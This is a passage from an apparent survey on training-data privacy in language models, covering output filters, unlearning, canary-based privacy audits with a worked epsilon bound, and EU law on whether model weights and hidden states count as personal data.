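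**Filtering outputs.** A service can compare each reply with an index of its training data and block long matches. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2023) built a filter that stopped every exact match, but the model still leaked training text with small changes in style. A filter that looks for 50-token matches also misses a ten-token email address, and a shorter limit would block ordinary phrases. Blocking can itself leak information, because a refusal to finish a particular passage suggests that the passage is in the training data. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter.

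**Unlearning.** The surest way to remove a record is to retrain the model without it, but that takes too much computation to do for every request. Approximate unlearning methods adjust the finished weights, for example by training the model to give the unwanted text a lower probability. This may suppress the text without removing every trace of it. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (Du, Wang and Ren, 2024) reports that supposedly forgotten texts could still be detected with high confidence. It also reports that unlearning can expose a text further, because an attacker can compare the model before and after.

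Failed extraction does not prove that unlearning worked, because any given extraction method misses many memorized texts. The proper test is to compare the model with models that never trained on the record being removed. Even successful unlearning does not affect copies of the weights that others have already downloaded.

### Auditing with planted records

A developer can test any of these protections by planting made-up records, often called canaries, in the training data. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) generated 6,000 canaries, added half to the training data and kept the other half as a control group. They scored each record by how much fine-tuning had raised its log-probability, as many membership attacks on fine-tuned models do. If the planted records score higher than the controls, the model has retained something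 about them.

The results give a lower bound on ε. *ContextLeak* (2025) uses the formula

ε ≥ max{log(TPR / FPR), log((1 − FPR) / (1 − TPR))},

which rearranges the limits on membership tests with δ left out. Suppose a test flags 600 of 3,000 planted records and 150 of 3,000 controls. The rates are 20% and 5%, so ε is at least log 4, or about 1.4, before allowing for chance. If the developer claimed ε = 1, the audit would point to an error in the software or the accounting. If the claim was ε = 8, the audit would be consistent with it but would not show that the true value is only 1.4.

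The size of the audit also limits the lower bound on epsilon it can establish. If the test flags none of 3,000 controls, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 0.1%, so the lower bound would be only about 6.9 even if the test caught every planted record.

The choice of planted records also matters. Random strings stand out, but they don't resemble anything a real user would write. Mitchell and colleagues instead had a language model write emails with its randomness turned up, which made the text unusual but still readable. The developer can inspect these records freely because they contain nothing private, and can repeat them to see how exposed a person with several records would be. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting them in the training run for the model that people will use.

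Researchers also audited synthetic text generated by a fine-tuned model. They trained another model on that text and tested it for records planted in the fine-tuning data. This was more sensitive to leaks than searching the text for matching phrases, because a record can slightly influence many synthetic examples without appearing in any of them.

Audits of privately trained models usually find much less leakage than the guarantee allows. The highest lower bound on ε in *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* was 0.131, for a claimed ε of 1. *UniAud* (2025) cites lower bounds of about 1.3 for models trained at ε = 4 when the auditor saw only outputs, and about 2.2 with access to the model's internals. Part of the gap comes from weak audits. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports lower bounds several times higher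 than earlier ones after optimizing the images planted in the training data for the audit, though the improvement was less consistent at ε = 1.

A membership audit is also a poor guide to which details someone could extract, as Hayes and colleagues had found for pretrained models. In Noor and colleagues' tests without noise, the window attack described earlier had an AUC of only 0.544 at predicting which planted details the models would reveal, while scores based on loss reached 0.691. An auditor who wants to know whether phone numbers can leak should therefore try to extract them.

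### When the law treats a model as anonymous

European data protection law applies to information about identifiable people. If a model's weights count as personal data, whoever holds them needs a legal basis for doing so and may have to respond to requests for deletion. These duties do not apply to anonymous weights, but they still apply to personal data in the model's training set, inputs and outputs.

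Wang and Asokan extracted real Enron email addresses from fine-tuned language models, and an email address containing a person's name is plainly personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that the weights of a large language model are not personal data, because training turns text into abstract mathematical relationships. Nikolaou and colleagues quote its view that it "remains doubtful whether any extractable data records constitute personal data", but the Enron addresses make that doubt hard to sustain for fine-tuned models.

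The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a different position in Opinion 28/2024, published in December 2024. It said that regulators must judge each model separately and cannot assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, the developer must show that the probability of someone extracting training data about a person directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the probability of someone obtaining such data through queries, even by accident. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

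The Board set no numerical threshold for "insignificant", but it listed relevant evidence, including the choice of training data, privacy-preserving training methods, and tests against membership inference, extraction and model inversion. A low ε per person, supported by an audit, would be strong evidence. An output filter would be weak evidence if the developer released the weights. It may be difficult for a general chatbot to qualify, because it can output facts about politicians and other well-known people that appear in thousands of documents, and differential privacy for each sequence does not prevent that.

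Later developments have focused more on who holds the data. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that data with names replaced by codes may be personal for an organisation that can identify the people, but not for one that has no reasonable means of doing so. Two months later, the European Commission proposed putting a similar approach into law. Under this approach, whether a model contains personal data could depend on whether someone has the weights and can make unlimited attempts to extract the data, or can only send queries to a monitored service.

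Hamburg's argument concerned weights, not the hidden states a model computes for each user. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that a system that stores, caches or transmits hidden states is handling the user's exact text, and should be subject to the same legal duties as one that holds the prompt. Their argument is convincing when the holder has the model's weights and the hidden states at every position, because attacks can then recover nearly every word. For example, a provider that deletes a patient's question about lithium but keeps the hidden states to build a safety monitor has not really deleted the question.

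The case is weaker for a single hidden state from the end of a prompt, because nobody has shown an efficient way to recover a long prompt exactly from it. A legal test based on reasonably likely means would have to consider what attackers can do in practice, so its result could change if someone develops a better attack.
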